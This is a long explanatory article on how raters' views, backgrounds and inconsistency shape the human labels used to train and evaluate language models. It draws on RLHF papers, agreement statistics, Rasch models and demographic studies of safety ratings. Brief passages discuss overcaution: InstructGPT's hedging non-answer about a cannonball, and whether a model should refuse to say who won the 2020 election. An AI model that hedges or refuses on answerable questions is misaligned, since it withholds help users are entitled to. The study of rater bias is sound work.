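# How Raters' Views and Backgrounds Affect Their Labels of AI Outputs on Questions of Opinion and of Fact

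## How human ratings train language models, and when a rater's view counts as an error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but also prone to reproducing whatever the text contained, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers therefore hire people to compare or score the model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. These people are called raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowd workers), and the judgments they record are called labels.

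A label depends on the rater as well as on the answer. Two careful raters can disagree about the same pair of answers because one knows more, because they read the instructions differently, or because they hold different political views. Whether a political difference counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted the label to record, which developers rarely specify.

### From a ranking to a changed model

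*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. A contractor read a prompt, such as a request for a short story about a bear at the beach, and ranked four to nine answers from versions of the model, best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a better and a worse answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36. About 40 contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts.

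The researchers then trained a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is a language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number, or score. Training raises the score of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. A statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other.

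In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model, trained on the choices of some 40 people, scored these answers without any of those people reading them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. After this training, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, an older model with 175 billion.

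When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told their raters to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that the raters therefore favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a rater's private leaning could reach the model in the same way as the researchers' instructions.

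AI companies still collect human labels. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Those raters work out what the user wanted and then score each answer from 1 to 7, according to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a summary of the reporting in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The criteria discourage flattery, for instance, and answers in which ChatGPT poses as a human with feelings. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Developers also use AI models as judges. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from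 Human Feedback* describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

### What a rater records

A ranking amounts to a series of pairwise choices about which of two answers is better. A score rates a single answer with a number, such as the InstructGPT rating of overall quality from 1 to 7. In a single-criterion judgment, the rater assesses one property of an answer, usually with a yes or no. Ouyang and colleagues had raters record whether an answer made up facts, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion, among other things.

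Some developers also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. Early Anthropic work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that raters could not declare a tie. Lambert notes that the researchers reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training the reward model, so a slight preference counted the same as a certain one.

Two sample prompts from Ouyang and colleagues, here with invented answers, show how the kinds of label apply.

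| | "What is the capital of California?" | "Who was the best human who ever lived?" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Sacramento. | Norman Borlaug, because his wheat saved so many people from famine. |
| Answer B | Los Angeles. | It depends on what you admire; here are four candidates. |
| Pairwise choice | Which answer is correct? | Which answer is better? |
| Score | How accurate is this answer, from 1 to 7? | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? |
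| Single criterion | Does the answer contain a false statement? | Does the answer express an opinion? |

The California prompt, paired with these questions, is a factual item because it has a checkable answer and the question states the standard for judging it. The prompt about the best human, with its choice and score, is an opinion item. People who agree on everything Borlaug did can still disagree about whether he ranks above a saint or a composer, and whether a chatbot should name anyone.

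### Opinion and fact as ends of a scale

An item consists of the prompt, the answers and the question the rater is asked, and changing the question can move the item far along the scale. For example, an answer about a proposed tax cut might give its cost as $40 billion a year and then describe who would gain. A rater asked "Is this figure right?" can check an official estimate. But if the question is "Is this answer fair?", a rater who thinks tax cuts reward effort may well judge the description differently from one who thinks they leave schools short of money.

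A prompt about a plain fact can also produce a label that reflects taste. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* illustrates a ranking with two replies about the capital of France, one that says only "Paris" and one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. Both name the right city, so the rater only has to decide whether the extra detail is welcome. The winning reply need not even be correct, only better than the alternative. Conversely, a prompt about opinion can produce a label that is nearly factual. A question about the best human is about as hard to check as a prompt can be, but a rater can come close to checking whether an answer to it expresses an opinion.

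Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's researchers asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content. The new questions depended less on raters' opinions but still left some room for them, since whether an answer is inappropriate for a customer assistant depends on the rater's idea of a good assistant.

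Many labels that matter for training fall between fact and opinion, where it is easy to confuse raters who hold different values with raters who interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. These raters might share the same values and still prefer different responses, because they are in effect answering different questions. A developer might address a difference in values by building models that adapt to different users, but should address a difference in interpretation by fixing the wording.

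### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to overrate, because raters who guess will also match some of the time. The statistic kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters match on 80% of items. If they are choosing between A and B, and each picks each letter half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If they are instead checking answers for violent content, and each says "no" about 82% of the time, chance agreement is roughly 70% (0.82 × 0.82 for a shared "no", plus 0.18 × 0.18 for a shared "yes") and kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also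 handles larger groups of raters, graded scales and missing labels.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported raw agreement of 72.6% (± 1.5) among the raters who produced the training data, and 77.3% (± 1.3) among a separate group who produced none of it. If chance agreement was 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The figures are dated and come from one company's contractors. They are also weak evidence against the idea that careful selection makes raters consistent, because OpenAI had screened the training raters, partly for agreement with its own researchers, but had not screened the second group, which agreed more often. The averages don't show which kinds of prompts raters disagreed on. The prompts ranged from story-writing to closed questions about a given text, and most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so nobody could identify the contested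 ones later.

Earlier OpenAI work shows why the correction for chance matters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who chose between two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a much lower rate, about 60% among the researchers themselves, but they were choosing among four texts, where guessing yields 25% agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.47, slightly above that of the InstructGPT training raters.

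Raters can show almost no agreement on questions of literary taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared writing by models that reason before they answer with writing by models that do not. Raw agreement barely exceeded 50%, and alpha averaged 0.07. One reader favoured the reasoning models in 70 to 80% of comparisons on most dimensions, while another preferred them overall in only 37%. Each reader's overall choices followed the qualities that reader weighted most, which suggests a difference in taste more than carelessness.

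Agreement figures alone cannot show whether raters disagree because of taste or for other reasons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous language, differing interpretation and plural values as sources of disagreement besides error. Carelessness is another source. International Business Times relays the account of a contractor who chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Inconsistent labels can also bias the result in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. High agreement does not prove neutrality either, because raters who share political views will tend to agree about political answers, and kappa does not detect their shared leaning.

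### Three roles for a rater

Whether a rater's view counts as an error depends on the rater's role. Coyne's philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (April 2026) distinguishes three models of that role: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for a developer who has no time to judge every case. They should answer as the developer would, and a developer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. It therefore makes sense to choose raters who reproduce the developer's judgments and to test them against the developer's own answer key. Coyne reasonably classifies InstructGPT as extension, because Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences through the instructions they wrote and the questions they answered in a shared chat room.

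Raters who supply evidence tell the developer something it does not already know. For a question of fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, the developer should look for experts and can expect competent raters to converge. To learn what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive, the developer does better with a representative pool than an expert one. Disagreement is then part of the finding, and Coyne advises keeping the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority verdict.

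Raters with authority settle the question, and Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature". Their labels give the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not any independent standard proves them right. A lone contractor lacks this authority. A group might have it if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to let it decide. As with a legislature, high agreement among these raters is not a test of quality.

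Leakage is the influence of a rater's own views on a label meant to record something else, so whether a view counts as leakage depends on the rater's role. Suppose a rater thinks chatbots should never rank human beings, and therefore picks the answer with four candidates over the one that names Borlaug, although the developer's policy is to answer such questions directly. If the rater's job is to extend that policy, the choice is leakage. If the job is to judge what most users would like, the view may bias the label. It distorts the estimate if the rater mistakes it for common opinion, but does no harm if most people happen to share it. In a poll that asks a representative sample for their own preferences, the view is a data point, and the main risk of bias is in who is sampled. On a panel with authority over how the model should behave, expressing that view is the rater's job, and a quality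 check that discarded the label would make the result worse.

Real instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters were instructed to ensure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne objects that a rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of those words. The guidance for the final evaluations made the role even less clear, because raters were to decide borderline cases by asking themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question is about the rater's own preference, even though the pipeline was built to copy the researchers' preferences, so it would be odd to call an honest answer leakage of the rater's views.

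Classifying whole projects is also less certain than the definitions suggest. Coyne assigns Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work to the evidence role because the researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. That freedom would suit a panel with authority equally well. However, Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the sophistication of their dialogues, not as a sample of the public, which counts against seeing them as such a panel.

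### The 2020 election as a test

Coyne's example of political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. One answer might say that Joe Biden won, while another might decline to discuss elections and point the user to official sources. Coyne assigns this choice to the authority role while granting that the question of who won has an objective answer. Coyne argues that a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the developer should seek binding input from the community its decision will affect.

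The account works well as long as the developer asks separate questions. "Is the statement in answer A true?" is a question of fact. If A says that fraud did not decide the election, a rater who marks it false because they believe fraud did has made a sincere error, and a more representative pool would not correct it. "Which answer fits our policy on elections?" is a question of extension, in which the rater applies the developer's policy, and the same belief is leakage if it sways the label. The developer can put "Should the model answer this question or decline?" to a panel with the authority to decide, whose members are there to give their own views.

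Panel members' beliefs about the fact also shape their views about refusal. One member may vote for B because they think companies should keep out of elections, and another because they think answer A is a lie. Their labels are identical, and on a panel with authority both count, so a mistaken belief about a checkable fact affects whether the model states that fact. Coyne's main recommendation, to break rating into separate dimensions and give each a suitable pipeline, would partly address this problem. If panel members answered the factual question separately from the policy question, a developer could see how much of the support for refusal came from people who had the fact wrong.

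It is harder to decide what to do about those people. Excluding them makes the panel less representative, and its authority rests mostly on being representative. Coyne accepts that such a panel's discretion can be limited, and that it must read a word like "harmful" reasonably, but offers no test for where the limit lies. An ordinary comparison gives raters even less guidance, because they are asked only which answer is better. A vote for B could then express a belief about the election, a guess at company policy or a wish about how chatbots should behave, and the label doesn't show which.

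## Separating the rater's part of a label from the item's

With many labels from raters who judged the same items, a statistician can separate some of the influences that a single label mixes together, by treating each score as a sum:

score = item quality + rater severity + attribute-by-item effect + noise

Item quality is the score an item would get from the average rater in the pool, so it measures quality only if the pool's judgment is sound. Severity is how much higher or lower one rater scores all items than the other raters do. The attribute-by-item effect is a difference between groups of raters that depends on the item's content. For example, liberals and conservatives might score an answer about gun control differently but agree about a recipe. Noise is the remaining variation in scores, caused by things like a misread sentence or a misclick.

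### A worked example

Suppose two answers to a political question each have a quality of 60 out of 100, but one leans left and the other right. Rater R, who is on the right, is 10 points more generous about everything than rater L, who is on the left. Each rater also adds 8 points to the answer on their own side and takes 8 from the other.

| | Left-leaning answer | Right-leaning answer | Gap (left minus right) |
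|---|---|---|---|
| Rater L | 60 + 0 + 8 = 68 | 60 + 0 − 8 = 52 | +16 |
| Rater R | 60 + 10 − 8 = 62 | 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 | −16 |

If a developer asks each rater which answer is better, R's generosity doesn't affect the choice, because it adds 10 points to both answers. The political effect remains, and the two raters choose different answers.

Differences in raters' severity distort comparisons when different raters score different answers. If R scored only the left-leaning answer and L only the right-leaning one, the left-leaning answer would score higher, 62 to 52, entirely because R is generous.

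Adding raters averages out noise, but it removes the political effect only if the two sides are balanced. With three raters like L for every one like R, the left-leaning answer averages 66.5 and the right-leaning one 58.5, regardless of the pool's size.

### What a variance share means

Variance measures the spread of a set of scores as their average squared distance from the mean. The four scores in the table have a mean of 65 and a variance of 89. R's generosity alone would put every score 5 points from the mean, which contributes 25 (5 squared), and the political effect contributes 64 (8 squared). Severity therefore accounts for 28% of the variance and the attribute-by-item effect for 72%. Item quality accounts for none, because the two answers are equally good. An analyst who left the attribute-by-item effect out of the model would count that 72% as noise.

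Real datasets have thousands of items and many raters who each label only a few, so researchers often use mixed-effects models. A fixed effect is one number that applies throughout the data, such as the average difference between older and younger raters. A random effect gives each item, or each rater, its own offset and treats the offsets as draws from a bell curve. The model estimates the curve's width and moves offsets based on few labels closer to the average.

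Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, fitted mixed-effects models to ten datasets in which raters had labeled texts, mostly social media posts, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The models treated rater attributes such as age, gender and, in some cases, attitudes as fixed effects, and each text as a random effect. Rater attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in labels, and the text explained up to about 70%. Between 25% and 70% of the variance was explained by neither.

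The models had no attribute-by-item term, so the small shares cover only differences that run in the same direction across all the texts. They don't show that raters' backgrounds barely matter. In the worked example, L and R have opposite political effects on the two answers, and a model without that term would miss both. Hu and Collier also analysed a survey question about the 2012 US presidential vote, where the attributes explained 72% of the variance. They suggest political polarisation as the reason. Another reason is probably that everyone answered the same question, so opposite effects on different items could not cancel out.

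Measured attributes also miss some lasting differences between people. *iNews* (2025), a study of how strongly news posts arouse readers, compares a model containing 47 reader traits with one that gives each reader a separate random effect. If the second model explains much more of the variation, readers differ in stable ways that the 47 traits do not capture.

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) estimates both severity and an attribute-by-item effect from 44,813 hate-speech ratings of comments about people of colour. White raters gave slightly higher scores on average than raters of colour. The groups also differed in which features of a comment predicted a high score, with raters of colour reacting more to material that depended on context, such as Spanish-language arguments within a community. The reported test statistics imply that the average difference accounts for roughly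 0.2% of the variance left over by the other terms, and the content-dependent difference for roughly 1.9%. Both are small, but an analysis of averages alone would have missed the larger one.

### A fitted model of labels about global warming

Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, built a model with explicit terms for the raters. They showed 398 US crowd workers sentences from news articles and asked whether each sentence agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the statement that global warming is a serious concern. Raters were supposed to report the writer's view, not their own, so their politics should not have affected the labels. Eight people labelled each of the 2,050 sentences.

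The model adds two numbers, the sentence's stance and the rater's bias. Two cut-points divide the resulting scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". The rater's bias has two parts that are added together, one predicted from attributes such as party and gender, and one specific to the individual.

Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to label a typical sentence "agree". Luo and colleagues had expected Republicans to choose "agree" more often, reasoning that someone sceptical of global warming is quicker to think a sentence exaggerates the threat. Women were about 1.04 times as likely as men to choose "agree", though they were under-represented in the sample.

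These small effects are reassuring about a task with a fairly clear question. However, the model gives each rater the same bias on every sentence. If Republicans read alarming sentences as more alarmed than others did, and doubtful sentences as more doubtful, the two shifts would partly cancel in the average, so the figure of 1.05 doesn't rule out larger effects on particular sentences.

### Rasch measurement

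Rasch models come from educational testing, where examiners have long had to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the harshness of the marker. The many-facet version estimates all three on a common scale. Researchers at Berkeley used it to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social media comments that raters assessed on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises its target. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) gives the equation:

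log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one answer category over the category just below it, such as "strongly agree" over "agree". On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question (a comment must be more hateful to count as calling for genocide than as disrespectful), α is the rater's severity, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra step needed to reach that category. If the other three terms add up to 1, a rater with a severity of 0 has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of choosing the higher category, while a rater with a severity of 1 has even odds.

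Correcting for rater severity can change which AI system looks best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries in OpenAI's early work on human feedback. Some raters were consistently lenient and others harsh. One also kept to the middle of the seven-point scale, a habit called centrality. Among the systems, a model trained without human feedback had the highest raw average. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both that model and the summaries written by people. This is weak evidence about the systems themselves, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit each system separately, which leaves no firm common scale for comparing them. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

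The method also needs different raters to score some of the same items. If only one group scores a batch of summaries, low scores could come from harsh raters or from poor summaries, and the method can't separate the two.

The standard model has no attribute-by-item term. It treats all raters as equally consistent and usually gives each rater one severity for everything they judge, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. L and R from the worked example would come out as a strict rater and a generous one, and their politics would appear only as poor fit between the model and the data. The builders of the hate-speech corpus used fit statistics, among other indicators, to remove raters whose labels seemed poor. This is sensible if misfit comes from carelessness, but it could also remove careful raters whose views differ from the majority's on certain targets.

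### Differential item functioning

Test designers call an attribute-by-item effect differential item functioning. An exam question shows it when pupils of equal ability have different chances of answering correctly because they belong to different groups. For example, a maths problem that relies on the rules of cricket is harder for pupils who have never seen a match. With ratings, the equivalent check is whether raters who are equally severe overall still differ on particular content.

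Researchers can look for this by fitting the model several times. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) describes fitting a separate Rasch model to the items that mention each of eight social groups, so each rater gets eight scores for readiness to see hate speech instead of one. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) uses a related test and reports that raters of different ages and personalities answered a set of questions about hateful content in different patterns, though the test does not show what those raters believed about hate speech.

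Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, added such terms to the equation itself and applied it to AI raters. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the Berkeley corpus's ten questions. They held fixed the comment scores and question difficulties from the human ratings, so that each model's severity was measured on the human scale. All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they were more likely to report signs of hatefulness. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

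Each model's severity varied widely between questions. The models were more likely than their overall severity predicted to call a comment hate speech when asked directly, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Severity also depended on the group a comment targeted, with a statistically significant effect in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. Every model saw hatefulness in comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, and most saw it less readily in comments about gay people. Because human ratings set the scale, these results show where the models differ from people, but not whether the models or the people are biased.

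The same analysis found influences unrelated to the content. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less likely to give higher ratings. The models agreed closely on the violence question (an alpha of 0.758) even though its answer categories did not work in the intended order, so high agreement did not mean that the scale was sound. The study covers one corpus, largely in English, and took one answer per comment from each model.

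### Whether a rater would give the same label twice

Severity and attribute-by-item effects are worth estimating only if raters have stable judgments. Noise in their labels can have several causes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates a rater's stable view of which options fit an item from mistakes in reporting that view, and from the effect of having to pick one option when several fit. Ghafouri and colleagues use two ideas from behavioural science to ask whether raters have such a stable view.

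A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from survey research Converse published in 1964, which found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with wording or context. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have seen the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

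Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers during conversations, and PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

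Neither figure measures only rater error. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, and a rater can have good reason to score two different answers differently. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. An appendix to the paper gives 54.9% for a much larger pool at the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms cases all come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. Based on the percentages in the appendix, the rater correctly gave the more harmful prompt the higher score in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases.

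The three pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence. In 16.7% of cases, the scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But some of this difference comes from a shared reaction to the wording rather than instability in individual raters, because the first version averaged about 80 across all raters and the second about 65.

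### The 44 identical repeats

The strictest test used 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with a gap of at least 15 points. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion about the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, so scores could vary widely even when the answer could be checked.

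These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent, a limit they acknowledge. The classification is also partly circular. It relied on whether the content gave a rater any plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. A greeting might also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation, and the matching did not account for what came before.

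Raters can be much steadier on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. This is a looser test than 15 points in 100, since one point is a quarter of the scale's range. Still, these raters agreed with themselves far better than with each other, with an alpha between raters of 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have come from lasting differences between people rather than random answers.

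### What filtering removes

The finding that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flip after filtering depends on a different measure of inconsistency. PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same rater's scores. They then drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote. In the appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

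A thoughtful rater may find one privacy question harmless and another alarming, so varied scores within a theme are not necessarily unstable. The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency, but the link may be partly mechanical, since scores that are nearly all close to 100 have little room to vary. With only five voters, some verdicts would change anyway.

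In a mixed-effects model of 97 raters, political views, education, age and race had no clear effect on this kind of inconsistency. Differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the remaining variance, and differences between themes accounted for 51%. This result concerns only how much scores vary, so the same attributes could still predict which answers a rater favours.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better noise model, with separate settings for each rater, could account for all this. They reply that the two kinds of response need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no preference to recover, whereas a constructed preference contains some information if the wording stays fixed. That is right in principle, but a developer would need a more reliable way to tell them apart than judging from the content whether anyone could care about it. They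 also respond to the objection that the raters were simply inattentive, pointing out that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, although someone can pass a check and still rate a greeting carelessly. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Their most practical proposal is to show raters some items twice. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeats would catch people who answer at random, but not L and R, who would each give the same politically tilted scores every time. If a developer then discarded the inconsistent raters, people with settled political views would make up a larger share of the pool. To detect the effect of those views, the developer would need to record raters' attributes and have people from both political sides judge the same items.

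## Rater backgrounds and values that predict ratings of model outputs

In two public datasets, DICES-350 and PluriHarms, every rater judged how harmful or unsafe each item was on its own. Both datasets also record each rater's background. In a third dataset, PRISM, people scored several answers to the same question, so it also shows which answer each person preferred. Effects on harm scores don't necessarily carry over to these preferences, since scoring every answer more harshly doesn't change which one a rater scores highest.

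### Safety labels for chatbot replies

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety labels for conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot. Raters read up to five turns and judged the chatbot's last reply. Each of 123 raters in the US labelled all 350 conversations in the part called DICES-350. The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters as careless, for example because they gave every conversation the same label, and kept the labels from the other 104.

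Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rater's overall label "unsafe". Two raters with "unsafe" labels might therefore have objected to different things, one to a slur and the other to a product endorsement. About 60% of the overall labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

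In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. They chose this conversation to illustrate how far groups can differ, so it isn't typical of the 350 conversations in the study.

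To look for differences across all the conversations, *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared how well the members of a group agreed with each other and how well they agreed with everyone else. Both measures correct for chance, as alpha does. The ratio of the first to the second is above 1 when members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test for significance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a result as extreme.

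| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Race did, mainly because Latine raters (those of Latin American background) agreed with each other more than chance would predict. The clearest results came from combining race with gender. White men agreed with each other largely because they favoured "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with those in it, as did Asian women, so a developer would be wrong to treat either group as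 having one point of view.

The shuffling test accounts for the very small size of these groups, but nine White men are still a weak basis for conclusions about White men in general. The pattern also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to about 4,300 people in eight world regions who had rated the offensiveness of social media posts, and found that age did matter, as did region.

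Homan and colleagues measured how readily each group chose "unsafe" rather than how well its members agreed. They combined DICES-350 with ratings that people in the US and India gave to 990 more conversations, for 252 raters in total. Their mixed-effects models included a separate offset for each rater and each conversation. With other attributes held constant, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but their combination did. South Asian women were more likely than White men or women to see a problem, while East Asian women's odds of doing so were about half those of White men.

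Race on its own is significant in one analysis but not in the other. This may be because a group can choose "unsafe" as often as other raters do but object to different conversations, which lowers its agreement with them.

Some groups also reacted more strongly to serious harm. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points. However, there were just 10 Indigenous raters. Indigenous raters without a college education were also an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but the plausible range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no effect. The direction of the age effect is unclear because Homan and colleagues conclude that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe",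 but a passage in their results describes the opposite.

Ratings also varied with the rater's job. Safety experts who write rating guidelines also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these disagreements (30% of all conversations), the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". Most of those majority labels are errors if raters are meant to apply the company's policy, but the experts' labels may be the less accurate ones if raters are meant to show what the public finds unsafe.

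### Harm scores for prompts

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the US score 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Raters saw no chatbot answers and instead imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate response to each prompt. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. The instructions asked raters to follow their own values in between, so a score that reflects those values is not leakage.

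The prompts over-represent borderline cases. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and an algorithm selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. One was a request for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Raters disagreed more about prompts in the middle and upper part of the range than about benign ones, so differences between raters are probably larger in this dataset than they would be in ordinary chatbot traffic.

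Li and colleagues recorded 10 demographic attributes, including age, education, political views and experience of online abuse. They also measured moral concerns, life values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. They condensed the 21 psychological measures into three broad factors. One contrasts authority and power with concern for everyone's welfare, another combines concern for others with openness to ideas, and the third contrasts tradition with pleasure and excitement.

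A mixed-effects model then predicted each score from these 13 traits, with a separate offset for each prompt. Frequent social media users and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores. Men, more educated people and liberals gave lower scores. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict scores on their own.

Together, the traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between predicted and actual scores. In a separate model, prompt content explained 27.3%. Prompts about harm to children, self-harm or crime scored higher than those about psychological or social harm.

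The traits' share is small partly because this model, like those of Hu and Collier, does not let a trait's effect vary by item. Some of the significant results may also be due to chance, because the model has an offset for each prompt but none for each rater. It therefore treats all 15,000 scores as separate evidence about traits that vary only among 100 people, which makes the traits look like more reliable predictors than they are.

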